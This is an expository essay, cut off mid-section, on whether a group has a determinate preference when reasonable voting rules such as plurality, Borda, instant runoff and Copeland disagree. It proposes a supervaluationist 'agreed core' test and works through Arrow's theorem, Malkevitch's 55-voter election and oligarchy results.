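# Agreement among voting rules as a test of whether a group has a preference

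## Group preferences, voting rules and the proposed test

A group preference is a preference that people ascribe to several individuals as one body, as when they say that a committee prefers the older candidate or that a town wants a library more than a car park. Social choice theory, the field of economics and philosophy that studies collective decisions, treats a group's preference as derived from its members' preferences. There are many procedures for deriving it, and with three or more options, reasonable procedures can give different results from the same members' preferences.

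One proposed test for such cases is that a group determinately prefers one option to another only if every reasonable way of combining its members' preferences ranks that option higher. On this proposal, if reasonable ways of combining them conflict, there is no hidden fact about which option the group prefers. The test is modelled on supervaluationism, a theory of vague words on which "he is tall" is true of a man only if he counts as tall under every acceptable cutoff for tallness.

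### Five voters, four rules

A profile is the full list of the members' individual preferences, usually one ranking per person. An aggregation rule, such as a voting rule, turns a profile into a group winner or a group ranking. Theorists identify a rule by its inputs and outputs alone, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, so two procedures that always give the same result for the same profile count as one rule.

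Plurality ranks options by how many voters put them first. The Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, gives points for every position. With *m* options, a voter's first choice earns *m* − 1 points, the second *m* − 2, and so on down to zero for the last. Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places in each round and transfers the ballots that had it on top to their next remaining choice. The last option left wins.

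Copeland's rule gives an option one point for each other option it beats head to head, meaning that more voters rank it above the other option than below. *Voting Rules*, Procaccia and Singh's (2026) Harvard lecture notes, describes an older version by the medieval monk Ramon Llull, which awards a full point for a tie where the usual Copeland scoring gives half. An option that beats every other option head to head is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, Borda's contemporary and rival. Copeland's rule always selects a Condorcet winner if there is one, but the other three rules can fail to do so.

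In an example with five voters and three options, three voters rank *a* first, *b* second and *c* last. The other two rank *b* first, *c* second and *a* last.

| Rule | *a* | *b* | *c* | Group ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first places) | 3 | 2 | 0 | *a, b, c* |
| Instant runoff | wins | out in round 2 | out in round 1 | *a, b, c* |
| Copeland (contests won) | 2 | 1 | 0 | *a, b, c* |
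| Borda (points) | 6 | 7 | 2 | *b, a, c* |

There is a reasonable case for either winner. A majority, three of the five voters, ranks *a* first, but the other two rank it last, and nobody ranks *b* lower than second. Condorcet and Borda disagreed about whether a group's preference should depend only on how many people prefer *a* to *b*, or also on how far apart they rank the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, the dispute remains unsettled, with Mathias Risse and Steven Brams defending Condorcet's side and Donald Saari and Michael Dummett defending Borda's.

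### Why theory does not pick one rule

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule for three or more options can meet five obvious requirements at once, so those requirements cannot settle which rule to use. The rule must accept any possible profile. It must return a complete and transitive group ranking, where transitive means that if *x* is above *y* and *y* is above *z*, then *x* is above *z*. If every member ranks *x* above *y*, the group must too. The group's order of *x* and *y* must depend only on how the members order those two, a requirement called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Finally, there must be no dictator, meaning a member whose strict preferences always become the group's.

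The five voters' ballots show that the Borda count violates independence. *c* came last under every rule, and removing it from every ballot changes no voter's ranking of *a* and *b*. Yet with two options left, Borda gives *a* three points and *b* two, so the winner changes from *b* to *a*. Defenders of the Borda count can reply that *c* was relevant, because the two voters who placed *c* between *b* and *a* showed that *a* was their last choice of three.

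Every voting rule must give up at least one of Arrow's requirements, and his theorem doesn't settle which. Plurality and Borda give up independence. Deciding every pair by majority vote satisfies all the requirements except that it can fail to produce a consistent ranking. If one third of a group ranks *x, y, z*, another third *y, z, x* and the rest *z, x, y*, then two-thirds majorities prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*, so the group's majority preferences run in a circle. One can also drop the requirement that a rule handle every profile. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black studied groups whose options line up from left to right, as tax rates do, and whose voters each like an option less the further it lies from their favourite. In such a group majority preferences never run in a circle, and with an odd number of voters the median voter's favourite beats every other option.

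A more drastic option is to drop completeness. The Pareto dominance rule puts *x* above *y* only if every member does, and leaves all other pairs unranked. This makes it safe, but it ranks few pairs because one dissenter can leave any pair unranked.

Each of these ways around Arrow's theorem has its defenders. Much of the work since Arrow consists of characterizations, which are proofs that only one rule satisfies a given set of plausible conditions. Different sets single out different rules, so someone looking for *the* preference of the five voters finds several respectable rules in this literature, each known to fail some plausible condition.

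### Vague words and their sharpenings

A man who is 1.8 metres in height is a borderline case, neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. On a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* traces to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, measuring him again or thinking harder about the word would not settle whether he is tall. English speakers have never fixed the height at which someone becomes tall.

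"Tall" might mean at least 1.78 metres, or at least 1.85. Each acceptable way of making the word precise is a sharpening. A threshold of 1.2 metres is not a sharpening of "tall" for grown men, because it would count clearly short men as tall. The supervaluationist holds that "he is tall" is true of a man of two metres, because it is true on every sharpening, and false of a man of 1.5 metres, because it is false on every sharpening. For a man of 1.8 metres, it is true on some sharpenings and false on others, so the supervaluationist counts it as neither true nor false.

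Van Fraassen (1966) introduced the technique and its name in *Singular Terms, Truth-Value Gaps, and Free Logic* to deal with a different problem, the logic of names that refer to nothing, as in "Pegasus has a white hind leg". He let such sentences be true or false arbitrarily, in every possible combination, and kept only the values on which all the combinations agreed. The sentence about the hind leg therefore has no value, but "Pegasus has a white hind leg or he does not" is true because it is true in every combination.

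Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, worked this out in detail for vague language, with an argument that also bears on voting. If a small-ish blob lies on the border between pink and red, then "the blob is pink", "the blob is red" and "the blob is small" are all indefinite. But "the blob is pink and red" is false, while "the blob is pink and small" is indefinite. No method that computes the value of a conjunction from the values of its halves can produce this difference, because the halves have the same values in both cases. Sharpenings do produce it, because any line between pink and red puts the blob on one side or the other, so no sharpening makes it both. Fine calls such links among borderline claims penumbral connection.

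Many people find it odd that, on this theory, "He is tall or he is not tall" is true of the man of 1.8 metres even though neither half is true. Supervaluationists also have to give up some familiar patterns of inference, such as the step from "this assumption leads to a contradiction" to "this assumption is false". Fine himself later proposed a different approach to vagueness.

### The test

To get from tallness to groups, put rules in the place of sharpenings. The profile corresponds to the man's height: everyone can know it exactly. "The group prefers *x* to *y*" corresponds to "he is tall". An admissible rule is an aggregation rule that counts as a reasonable reading of "what the group prefers"; what qualifies a rule is a separate and difficult matter. Let *p* be a profile, let *A* be the set of admissible rules, and let *f*(*p*) be the ranking that rule *f* returns for *p*. Then:

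> The group determinately prefers *x* to *y* at *p* if and only if *x* is above *y* in *f*(*p*) for every *f* in *A*.

If *x* is above *y* in none of these rankings, it is determinately false that the group prefers *x* to *y*. If *x* is above *y* in only some of them, it is indeterminate whether the group prefers *x* to *y*, meaning that there is no fact about it rather than an unknown fact.

The formula adapts one from *Multidimensional Adjectives* (D'Ambrosio and Hedden, 2023), a study of words such as "athletic" that depend on several qualities at once. D'Ambrosio and Hedden combine speed, agility and endurance where a voting theorist combines people's preferences, and they count a sentence as determinately true when it is true under every admissible way of combining. They don't equate truth with determinate truth, so people who reject supervaluationism can still use their framework. Someone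 unpersuaded by Fine can likewise use the formula above to sort comparisons into agreed and disputed. Only the further claim that the disputed comparisons have no answer needs a theory like Fine's.

The comparisons on which all admissible rules give the same verdict form the agreed core. As a set of ordered pairs it is the intersection of the rankings:

> Core(*p*) = ⋂ *f*(*p*), taken over all *f* in *A*.

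Suppose that the admissible rules are plurality, instant runoff, Copeland and Borda. For the five voters, the core then contains *a* over *c* and *b* over *c*, but no comparison of *a* with *b*. "The group ranks *a* first" is neither true nor false, and neither is "the group ranks *b* first". It is still determinate that one of the two comes first, because each rule puts *a* or *b* on top. As with Fine's blob, this depends on applying one rule at a time to the whole profile. Taking the order of one pair from Borda and of another from plurality would be like moving the edge of pink without moving the edge of red.

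The core can contain few comparisons. *Voting Methods*, Eric Pacuit's encyclopedia entry, gives an example with 21 voters. Three rank the candidates *A, B, C, D*, five rank them *A, C, B, D*, seven rank them *B, D, C, A* and six rank them *C, B, D, A*. Plurality elects *A*, with eight first places. Borda elects *B*, with 44 points to 38 for *C*. But *C* is the Condorcet winner. The same four rules agree on only two comparisons, *B* over *D* and *C* over *D*. They agree on none involving *A*, because *A* is first under plurality and last under Copeland.

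The core is a partial order, meaning a transitive ranking that may leave some pairs uncompared. If every rule ranks *x* above *y* and *y* above *z*, then every rule also ranks *x* above *z*, because each rule is transitive. Adding a rule to the admissible set either removes comparisons from the core or leaves it unchanged.

Winner agreement is a weaker condition than agreement on a whole ranking. It holds when all admissible rules choose the same top option, even if they rank the others differently. Suppose the five voters also consider a fourth option, *d*, and all rank it first. Every admissible rule now elects *d*, though Borda still ranks *b* ahead of *a* and Copeland still ranks *a* ahead of *b*. That disagreement doesn't matter if the group only needs to choose one option.

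In the same case, every voter ranks *d* first, so the other three options tie at zero under plurality, even though all five voters rank *b* above *c*. A plurality ranking can therefore miss a unanimous preference, and if plurality is among the admissible rules, that preference drops out of the core. One could reasonably admit plurality for picking winners but exclude it for ranking. The two conditions would then use different sets of rules and could differ more than the definitions suggest.

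The test requires all the rules to agree because a majority can depend on which rules are listed. In the five-voter case, three of the four rules favour *a*. Llull's rule and several others always elect the Condorcet winner, so anyone could create a majority against Borda's rule by listing more rules of this kind. Such duplicates make no difference to a requirement of unanimity. Majorities of rules can also form cycles, as majorities of people can, and three transitive rankings are enough to produce one.

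A theorem supports the strict requirement. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, consider any collection of "perspectives", each of which classifies every sentence as true or false, and ask how overall truth might depend on them. They prove that supervaluationism is the only method that meets five conditions:

- it works for any combination of consistent perspectives;
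- whatever follows logically from overall truths is itself an overall truth;
- if the perspectives agree about everything, their shared view stands;
- the overall status of a sentence depends only on what each perspective makes of that sentence;
- every perspective makes a difference in at least one case.

The fourth condition is the one to contest. Without it, we could use other methods, such as choosing the overall view that differs least, in total, from the various perspectives. For voting, this would mean choosing the ranking closest to those of the four rules. That would give a definite answer more often, but it would recreate the original difficulty at a higher level, because there are several ways to measure closeness and they may disagree.

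The parts of the proposal come from literatures that are mostly separate. The profiles, the rules and Arrow's theorem come from social choice theory, and the sharpenings come from the philosophy of vagueness. D'Ambrosio and Hedden, who work on the meaning of adjectives, combined aggregation functions with a notion of determinate truth, and List and colleagues connected supervaluationism with the theory of how groups form joint judgements. A similar idea appeared much earlier in welfare economics, when Amartya Sen proposed in 1973 to call one distribution of income more unequal than another only when every relevant measure of inequality ranks it so. Piggins and Salles (2007), in *Instances of Indeterminacy*, note that this is close to supervaluationism and that economists have rarely applied the theory.

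### Indeterminate, unknown, tied, divided

When half the ballots are uncounted, nobody knows what the group prefers, and counting them will help. For the five voters, every ranking is known and the arithmetic is done, so there is nothing left to count.

One could still insist on ignorance by holding that one aggregation rule is correct, though nobody can tell which. Epistemicists about vagueness, of whom Timothy Williamson is the best known, similarly believe that tallness begins at an exact height that nobody can find out. List and colleagues show that if every sentence is, overall, either true or false and never both, and their first four conditions hold, then a single perspective must settle everything and the others count for nothing. Arrow's theorem about dictators follows from the same mathematics. So anyone who accepts those conditions, and thinks every claim about what a group prefers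 is either true or false and never both, has to believe in a privileged rule. Epistemicists can at least say that the usage of millions of speakers fixes the boundary of "tall" in some way too complicated to trace. It is harder to see what in the use of "the group prefers" would favour Borda over Copeland.

The test is for preferences, where there is no independent fact for the vote to track. When jurors vote on whether a defendant is guilty, disagreement between voting rules is instead a sign of ignorance. The defendant did or did not do it, whatever the jury concludes, so if two rules give different verdicts on the same votes, at least one verdict is wrong.

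Indeterminacy is different from a tie. Piggins and Salles explain the difference with an example from the philosopher John Broome, who doubted that there was any determinate answer to whether Salisbury Cathedral is more impressive than Stonehenge. If the two were exactly equal, any church slightly more impressive than Salisbury would have to beat Stonehenge. That seems wrong, because a slightly better spire would leave the comparison as unclear as before. The same is true of votes. If there are ten times as many voters as in the five-voter example, thirty rank *a, b, c* and twenty rank *b, c, a*. Borda puts *b* ahead of *a* by 70 points to 60, while *a* wins the head-to-head vote by 30 to 20. One more voter with the ranking *a, b, c* would break an exact tie, but here Borda still favours *b*, by 71 to 62, and the majority still favours *a*, by 31 to 20. A coin toss is a natural way to settle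 a tie, because neither option is better. It is much less obviously fair when the rules disagree, because the losing voters can point to a respectable rule that favours their choice.

For a supervaluationist, an indeterminate pair differs from an unranked one. On Sen's approach, if the measures of inequality conflict, it is false that the first distribution is more unequal and false that the second is. Broome calls this hard indeterminacy. Supervaluationism gives soft indeterminacy, where neither claim is true or false. Both approaches put the same pairs in the core, but they disagree about whether the five voters, as a group, prefer one of *a* and *b* to the other. Under soft indeterminacy, it is true that the group prefers one or the other, because each of the four rules ranks one strictly higher. Under hard indeterminacy this is false, and the group has no preference between them.

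Finally, disagreement among aggregation rules applied to the same profile is distinct from disagreement among the voters. The five voters are divided three to two over *a* and *c*, yet *a* over *c* is in the core because all the rules resolve that division the same way. With only two options, there is good reason to expect the rules always to agree. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule for two options that handles every profile, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds to added support, so that a single switched vote breaks a tie. If a rule must meet these conditions to be admissible, a vote of 51 to 49 gives the group a determinate preference even though its members are almost evenly split. Anyone who wants to avoid that result has to admit a rule that breaks a condition, such as one that requires a two-thirds majority for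 change, and then explain why the rule should favor the status quo.

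## Fifty-five voters for whom five rules name five winners

In *Who Should Win This Election*, a web page for students, Joseph Malkevitch (1999), a mathematician at York College in New York, presented an election among five candidates and asked who should win. He also asked what it would mean for democracies if different reasonable methods produced different winners. The electorate is invented, and voting rules seldom disagree this much in real elections. The 55 ballots are as follows.

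| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 18 | A, D, E, C, B |
| 12 | B, E, D, C, A |
| 10 | C, B, E, D, A |
| 9 | D, C, E, B, A |
| 4 | E, B, D, C, A |
| 2 | E, C, D, B, A |

Malkevitch (2022), in *Making Voting Equitable*, works through five ways of counting them, and each candidate wins once.

| Rule | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A 18, B 12, C 10, D 9, E 6 | A |
| Two-candidate runoff | B beats A, 37 to 18 | B |
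| Instant runoff | E, D and B drop out in turn, then C beats A, 37 to 18 | C |
| Borda | D 136, E 134, C 107, B 101, A 72 | D |
| Head-to-head majority | E beats A 37–18, C 36–19, B 33–22 and D 28–27 | E |

The two runoffs differ only in how fast they eliminate candidates. The two-candidate runoff keeps the two candidates with the most first places and drops the other three at once, including C. Instant runoff drops candidates one at a time. E goes first, and two of E's six ballots pass to C, which brings C to 12. D goes next, and all nine of D's ballots pass to C. C then has 21 first places to A's 18 and B's 16, so B is eliminated next.

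Malkevitch's handout misprints the contest between D and E as 18 to 37. The ballots give 27 to 28, and much of what follows depends on that one-vote margin.

The American Mathematical Society's *Voting and Elections* uses the same ballots to challenge the common idea that an election result comes from what the voters want, since only the counting changes. The column adds a sixth method, due to the psychologist Clyde Coombs, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the most last places until someone has a majority of first places. This method elects E, but after A is removed, D has 27 of the 55 first places, one short of a majority.

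### The agreed core, with and without plurality

We need whole rankings as well as winners to find the agreed core. In the remaining head-to-head contests, D beats C by 43 to 12 and B by 29 to 26, C beats B by 39 to 16, and every other candidate beats A by 37 to 18. The majority ranking is therefore E, D, C, B, A, and Copeland's rule gives the same order. Plurality gives the exact reverse, A, B, C, D, E.

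So if plurality, Borda and majority are the admissible rules, the core is empty. Plurality and majority are enough to empty it, since they disagree about all ten pairs. On the proposed test, this group does not determinately prefer any candidate to any other.

Now remove plurality. Borda ranks the candidates D, E, C, B, A, and differs from the majority ranking only over D and E. The core contains the other nine comparisons:

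> {D, E} above C, C above B, B above A, with D and E uncompared.

The group goes from having no determinate preferences to having nearly all of them solely because of one decision about which rules count as reasonable readings of "what the group prefers". The obvious objection to plurality is that its winner, A, is a Condorcet loser, a candidate who loses to every other candidate head to head. *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (2026) notes that Borda is the only positional scoring rule that never elects one. In plurality's defense, many people mean "got the most votes" when they say whom a group chose.

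Excluding plurality may not be enough to preserve the core. Instant runoff gives the ranking C, A, B, D, E if candidates are listed in reverse order of elimination. Adding that ranking to Borda's and the majority's shrinks the core from nine comparisons to two, C over A and C over B. The two-candidate runoff, with the eliminated candidates ordered by first-place votes, gives B, A, C, D, E, and adding this ranking removes the remaining two comparisons. Both runoffs eliminate candidates by counting first-place votes, so someone who rejects plurality as a way of *ranking* because it ignores the rest of the ballot has a similar reason to reject these orders. But they would have to make that argument, and it would not show that the runoffs are bad ways to pick a winner.

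The core leaves only D and E unranked relative to each other, and a single voter could change that. If one of the twelve voters who rank B, E, D, C, A swapped E and D, D would beat E by 28 to 27 and would lead under Borda too, and the core would then be a complete ranking. The indeterminacy in the earlier example with fifty voters was more robust, because an extra ballot did not change the result under either rule.

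### When all scoring rules agree

Plurality and Borda are both positional scoring rules. Such a rule gives a candidate *s*₁ points for each first place, *s*₂ for each second place, and so on down to *s*ₘ for last place among *m* candidates. No place earns fewer points than the place below it, and first place earns more than last. With five candidates, plurality gives 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 points and Borda gives 4, 3, 2, 1, 0.

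There is a simple way to tell whether every rule in this family agrees about two candidates. Let *T*ₖ(*x*) be the number of voters who put *x* somewhere in their top *k* places. Then:

> *x* scores at least as high as *y* under every positional scoring rule if and only if *T*ₖ(*x*) ≥ *T*ₖ(*y*) for every *k* from 1 to *m* − 1.

To prove it, think of each voter as paying out points in instalments. Every candidate on the ballot gets *s*ₘ. Every candidate in the top *m* − 1 places gets a further *s*ₘ₋₁ − *s*ₘ, and in general every candidate in the top *k* gets a further *s*ₖ − *s*ₖ₊₁. With *n* voters, the total is

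> score(*x*) = *n* · *s*ₘ + Σ (*s*ₖ − *s*ₖ₊₁) · *T*ₖ(*x*), summed over *k* = 1, …, *m* − 1.

The first term is the same for everyone, so

> score(*x*) − score(*y*) = Σ (*s*ₖ − *s*ₖ₊₁) · (*T*ₖ(*x*) − *T*ₖ(*y*)).

No instalment is negative, so if *x* has at least as many top-*k* places as *y* for every *k*, no term in the sum is negative and *x* scores at least as high as *y*. Conversely, if *y* has more top-*k* places than *x* for some *k*, then *y* scores higher than *x* under the rule that gives one point to each of a voter's top *k* candidates and nothing to the rest.

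Statisticians call this relation first-order stochastic dominance, and *A stochastic dominance analysis of ranked voting systems with scoring* (Stein, Mizzi and Pfaffenberger, 1994) applied it to elections. In the earlier five-voter example, *a* and *b* both dominate *c*. Neither dominates the other, because more voters rank *a* first but more rank *b* in the top two.

For Malkevitch's voters, the counts are:

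| Voters who place the candidate in their | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| top 1 | 18 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| top 2 | 18 | 26 | 21 | 27 | 18 |
| top 3 | 18 | 26 | 21 | 45 | 55 |
| top 4 | 18 | 37 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

Adding up a column gives the candidate's Borda score, because Borda gives one point for each step up a voter's ranking. No candidate dominates another, because in every pair the candidate with more first places falls behind in a lower row. For B and C, this happens only in the last row.

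Scoring rules alone can elect any of the five, without runoffs or majority comparisons. Plurality elects A. With 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 points for first to fifth place, B wins with 38, ahead of A and D on 36. With 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0, C beats D by 65 to 64. Borda elects D. Giving one point to each of a voter's top three elects E, whom all 55 voters rank in their top three. The core is therefore empty for anyone who admits every scoring rule. Admitting only Borda requires a reason for spacing the points equally between ranks.

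Even when one candidate dominates another, a majority may prefer the dominated candidate. Suppose that of seven voters, three rank *x, y, z*, two rank *y, z, x* and two rank *z, x, y*. Three voters put *x* first and two put *z* first. Five have *x* in their top two, and four have *z*. Every scoring rule therefore places *x* above *z*, yet four of the seven voters prefer *z* to *x*. The top-*k* counts record how high voters place each candidate but not which candidates are below it on the same ballot, and a majority contest depends on that information.

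### What the core must contain, and when it stops being a ranking

Adding admissible rules can shrink the core, but it can't remove a unanimous preference if every rule respects unanimity, meaning that it ranks *x* above *y* whenever all members do. Borda and Copeland both respect unanimity. If everyone ranks *x* above *y*, *x* earns more Borda points than *y* on every ballot. It also has a higher Copeland score, because it beats *y* head to head and does at least as well as *y* against every other option.

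The core can include comparisons that many voters reject. Malkevitch's voters are not unanimous about any pair, so a test that required all *voters* to agree would find no group preference, even with plurality excluded, but the core of Borda and majority has nine comparisons. The closest is D over B, which 26 of the 55 voters reject.

If raw majority voting is among the admissible rules, the core is no longer guaranteed to be transitive, because majority preferences can be cyclic. The seven voters above, for example, prefer *x* to *y* by 5 to 2, *y* to *z* by 5 to 2, and *z* to *x* by 4 to 3. Borda gives *x* eight points, *y* seven and *z* six. Borda and majority voting therefore agree on *x* over *y* and *y* over *z* but disagree about *x* and *z*, so the comparisons they agree on do not form a partial order.

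One repair is to replace raw majority with Copeland. Each option wins one contest, so Copeland ties all three and no strict comparison survives in the core. In *The Condorcet set*, Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2014) offer a less blunt repair for when the majorities form a cycle. They argue that a believer in majority rule could defend any complete ranking for which no other ranking keeps all the same majority verdicts and at least one more. For the seven voters, these rankings are *x, y, z*; *y, z, x*; and *z, x, y*, each of which overrules one majority.

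One could treat each of these rankings as admissible. The core is then a partial order again, though for the seven voters it is empty. As Nehring and colleagues put it, a majoritarian can avoid impossibility this way but may have to accept indeterminacy. They prove that the indeterminacy can be total, because for some profiles every comparison in one defensible ranking is reversed in another. The majorities in Malkevitch's profile, however, are consistent, so E, D, C, B, A is the only defensible ranking of this kind.

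### A favourite who is nobody in particular

If plurality, Borda and majority are again the admissible rules, the winners for the 55 voters are A, D and E. As with the five voters, it is true that the group has a favourite, because each rule elects someone, but it is not true of any particular candidate that he or she is the favourite. That claim is false for B and C, since none of the three rules elects them, and neither true nor false for A, D and E.

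The oddity comes down to the order of two phrases. Write *W*(*f*, *x*) for "rule *f* puts *x* first". Then

> for every *f* there is an *x* such that *W*(*f*, *x*)

is true, while

> there is an *x* such that for every *f*, *W*(*f*, *x*)

is false. Supervaluationism needs only the first for the sentence "some candidate is the group's favourite" to be true. Ordinary speech has something similar. A bookshop that has taken payment for a novel owes the customer a copy, though there is no particular copy on the shelf that it owes.

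The comparison with the customer is imperfect. Any copy will do for the customer, but A's supporters would not accept E as just another way of having the group's favourite. People also normally expect that if a group has a favourite, someone with all the facts could say who it is. Here everyone has all the facts, and the five rules still name five different winners.

Anyone who finds this intolerable can treat the gaps in the core as hard indeterminacy in Broome's sense, which makes it plainly false that the 55 voters have a favourite. Either way, the test does not produce a winner.

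### Giving each member a veto

Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, proved that there is very little room for an incomplete ranking that meets Arrow's other conditions and leaves fewer gaps than the Pareto dominance rule. If a rule accepts every profile, respects unanimity, satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and always returns a transitive ranking, possibly with gaps, then the group contains an oligarchy. If all the oligarchs prefer *x* to *y*, so does the group, whatever anyone else thinks. If two oligarchs disagree about *x* and *y*, the group leaves that pair unranked.

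The proof is short given a lemma that also appears in proofs of Arrow's theorem. Under these conditions, if a set of members gets its way on one pair when everyone else opposes it, it gets its way on every pair. Such a set is called decisive. The whole group is decisive by unanimity, so a smallest decisive set *G* exists.

Suppose that Ann, a member of *G*, prefers *x* to *y* while the others in *G* prefer *y* to *x*. Suppose also that there is a third option *w*, and that Ann ranks the three *x, w, y*, the others in *G* rank them *y, x, w*, and everyone outside *G* prefers *w* to *y*. All of *G* prefer *x* to *w*, so the group does too. If the group also preferred *y* to *x*, then by transitivity it would prefer *y* to *w*. But only the members of *G* other than Ann prefer *y* to *w*. If they prevailed against everyone else, they would be a decisive set smaller than *G*, and no such set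 exists. So the group cannot prefer *y* to *x*, and Ann has a veto. A slightly stronger argument, using full transitivity, also rules out a tie.

Weymark describes a trade-off between treating members equally and ranking every pair of options. An oligarchy of one is Arrow's dictator, who leaves almost no pair unranked. If the rule must treat all members alike, the oligarchy has to include everyone, and any disagreement about a pair leaves it unranked. Under a slightly stronger unanimity condition, the only such rule ranks *x* at least as high as *y* exactly when every member does.

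Allan Gibbard had found the companion result in 1969–70, but it went unpublished for over forty years. Gibbard (2014), in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, kept the ranking complete but allowed ties to be intransitive, so that *x* may tie with *y* and *y* with *z* while *x* beats *z*. The outcome is again an oligarchy, with ties where Weymark's ranking leaves options unranked. Gibbard called it a "liberum veto" oligarchy, after the right of any single deputy in the old Polish parliament to block its business. If the oligarchs are few, the system is undemocratic, and if they are everyone, "social decision is paralyzed by the slightest controversy", in a passage that Duddy and Piggins (2016) quote in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*.

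### How the core escapes, and the price

The core of Borda and Copeland accepts every profile, respects unanimity, treats voters alike and is always transitive. If it also satisfied independence, then by Weymark's theorem each of the 55 voters would have a veto, and the core would rank nothing. It ranks nine of the ten pairs, so it violates independence.

The core inherits this failure from Borda, so whether this group determinately prefers E to D depends on where its members rank C. If all 55 voters move C to the bottom of their ballots and change nothing else, E still beats D by 28 to 27. But Borda, which previously had D ahead, now gives E 153 points and D 148. Both rules then rank E above D, so the comparison enters the core.

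That is a problem for anyone who thinks a group's preference between two options should depend only on those two options. Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, separates two demands within Arrow's framework. Independence requires that opinions about unavailable options not affect the group's choice. Fixity requires that the choice follow from one standing group preference, whatever options are available.

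If C withdrew from Malkevitch's election, officials could strike C from the ballots and recount, and E would then lead D under Borda by 98 to 93. Opinions about C would no longer matter, but the order of D and E would have changed with the list of candidates. If officials kept the old scores instead, D would stay ahead of E, but only because of what voters thought of a candidate who is no longer standing. Anyone who uses Borda in the test has to give up one demand or the other. If they give up fixity, "the group determinately prefers E to D" is short for a claim about a particular list of options.

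The escape has a second limit. *Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) defines an oligarchy's output as the intersection of the oligarchs' rankings. The core applies the same operation to rules, so it gives the veto to rules instead of voters. Gibbard's complaint about large oligarchies therefore applies to long lists of admissible rules, as the full family of scoring rules has already shown. The difference is that people can argue about whether a rule deserves its veto, but they can't reasonably exclude a voter for being inconvenient.

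Duddy and Piggins try to soften the veto. They let "the group prefers *x* to *y*" be true to a degree between 0 and 1, for instance the share of members who prefer *x*. A lone dissenter can then stop the claim from being fully true but cannot make it fully false. They prove that Arrow's conditions still lead to an oligarchy, but its members may hold only this weak veto. Whether they do depends on how transitivity is defined for degrees of truth, in particular on whether two positive degrees may combine to give zero.

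Under the share-of-members rule, the degree to which a group preference is true is the share of members who hold it. If one voter ranks *z, x, y* and another *y, z, x*, then half prefer *x* to *y*, half prefer *y* to *z*, and nobody prefers *x* to *z*. For those who accept degrees of truth, this rule is less brittle than the core. It would make D over B, at 29 votes to 26, only slightly more than half true, whereas the core of Borda and majority makes it simply true.

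### Members who reserve judgment

All of this assumes that each voter can rank every option, but people often can't, for reasons that may resemble the group's. Someone unsure how likely a recession is might prefer one policy under some plausible estimates and a different policy under others. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura 2025) models such a person as having a set of probability estimates. The person judges *X* at least as good as *Y* only if *X* has at least as high an expected utility under every estimate in the set. This condition has the same form as the agreed core, with estimates in place of voting rules.

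Under the usual unanimity principle, called the Pareto principle, a group should judge *X* at least as good as *Y* if every member does. The principle does not apply when some members withhold judgment. Kurata and Nakamura study a counterpart, Pareto\*, under which the group should not judge *X* at least as good as *Y* if *no* member does. Pareto\* nearly forces dictatorship, even though it sounds harmless.

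Their example has two politicians, Ann and Bob, and a choice between the status quo, worth 0 to both, and a reform whose effects depend on which of two states of the world occurs. In the first state Ann gets 30 and Bob gets −70, and in the second their payoffs are swapped. Both think the probability of the first state is between 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.8 the reform is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 to Ann, so she won't say that the status quo is at least as good. At 0.2 it is worth 10 to Bob, so he won't say so either. By Pareto\*, the group may not say that the status quo is at least as good.

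But in either state, one of them gains 30 from the reform and the other loses 70. A group that weighs Ann and Bob equally must therefore prefer the status quo, whatever it believes about the probabilities. Ann and Bob agree only because she expects the first state and he expects the second. Kurata and Nakamura call this spurious unanimity.

The general theorem assumes that each member cares about some pair of outcomes to which everyone else is indifferent. Pareto\* then allows the group's tastes to reflect more than one person's only if everyone whose tastes count shares a single, exact probability estimate. Otherwise the group has to adopt one member's tastes alone. The rules in an agreed core cannot reach quite this sort of spurious agreement, because they all use the same ballots and involve no separate guesses about the world.

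Restricting Pareto\* to cases where the members' tastes don't conflict removes the problem. Suppose that Ann and Bob would both get 30 from the reform in the first state and −70 in the second, so the reform is at least as good as the status quo only if the first state is at least 0.7 likely. Ann puts its probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and Bob between 0.2 and 0.3. Neither is prepared to say that the reform is at least as good as the status quo, but a group that kept only Ann's highest estimate, 0.8, would say that it is. The restricted principle forbids this. Whichever estimate is picked from each member, the group must keep some weighted average of those estimates.

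*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) covers the case where the probabilities are known but members are unsure of their own tastes. Each member has a set of utility functions and judges one gamble at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. Because there are no probability estimates to disagree about, the full Pareto\* principle no longer leads to dictatorship. If all the members' functions rank some pair of outcomes the same way, the principle holds exactly when the group's set includes, for every choice of one function per member, some weighted sum of the chosen functions. The group must therefore keep any function that all members share. The ordinary Pareto principle would let the group keep just one weighted sum and discard the rest.

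Unanimity sets a lower limit on the agreed core by including every preference that all members share, and Pareto\* sets an upper limit by excluding any comparison that no member is willing to make. An official could easily break the upper limit by filling in the blanks on undecided voters' ballots, say alphabetically, to give Borda and Copeland complete rankings. Both rules might then agree that the group prefers A to B when none of its members does.

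## What "healthier" means when there are several ways to weigh health

The agreed core resembles an idea in the study of word meaning. Whether Suzy is healthier than Bill depends on their hearts, joints, freedom from disease and much else, and no rule of English fixes how much each counts. D'Ambrosio and Hedden call adjectives like "healthy" multidimensional, and their other examples include "democratic", "rational" and "good". The context of a conversation rules out some ways of combining the dimensions. If the remaining ways rank Suzy and Bill differently, it is vague which is healthier.

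### Suzy and Bill

Suppose a doctor scores both of them from 0 to 10 on three dimensions.

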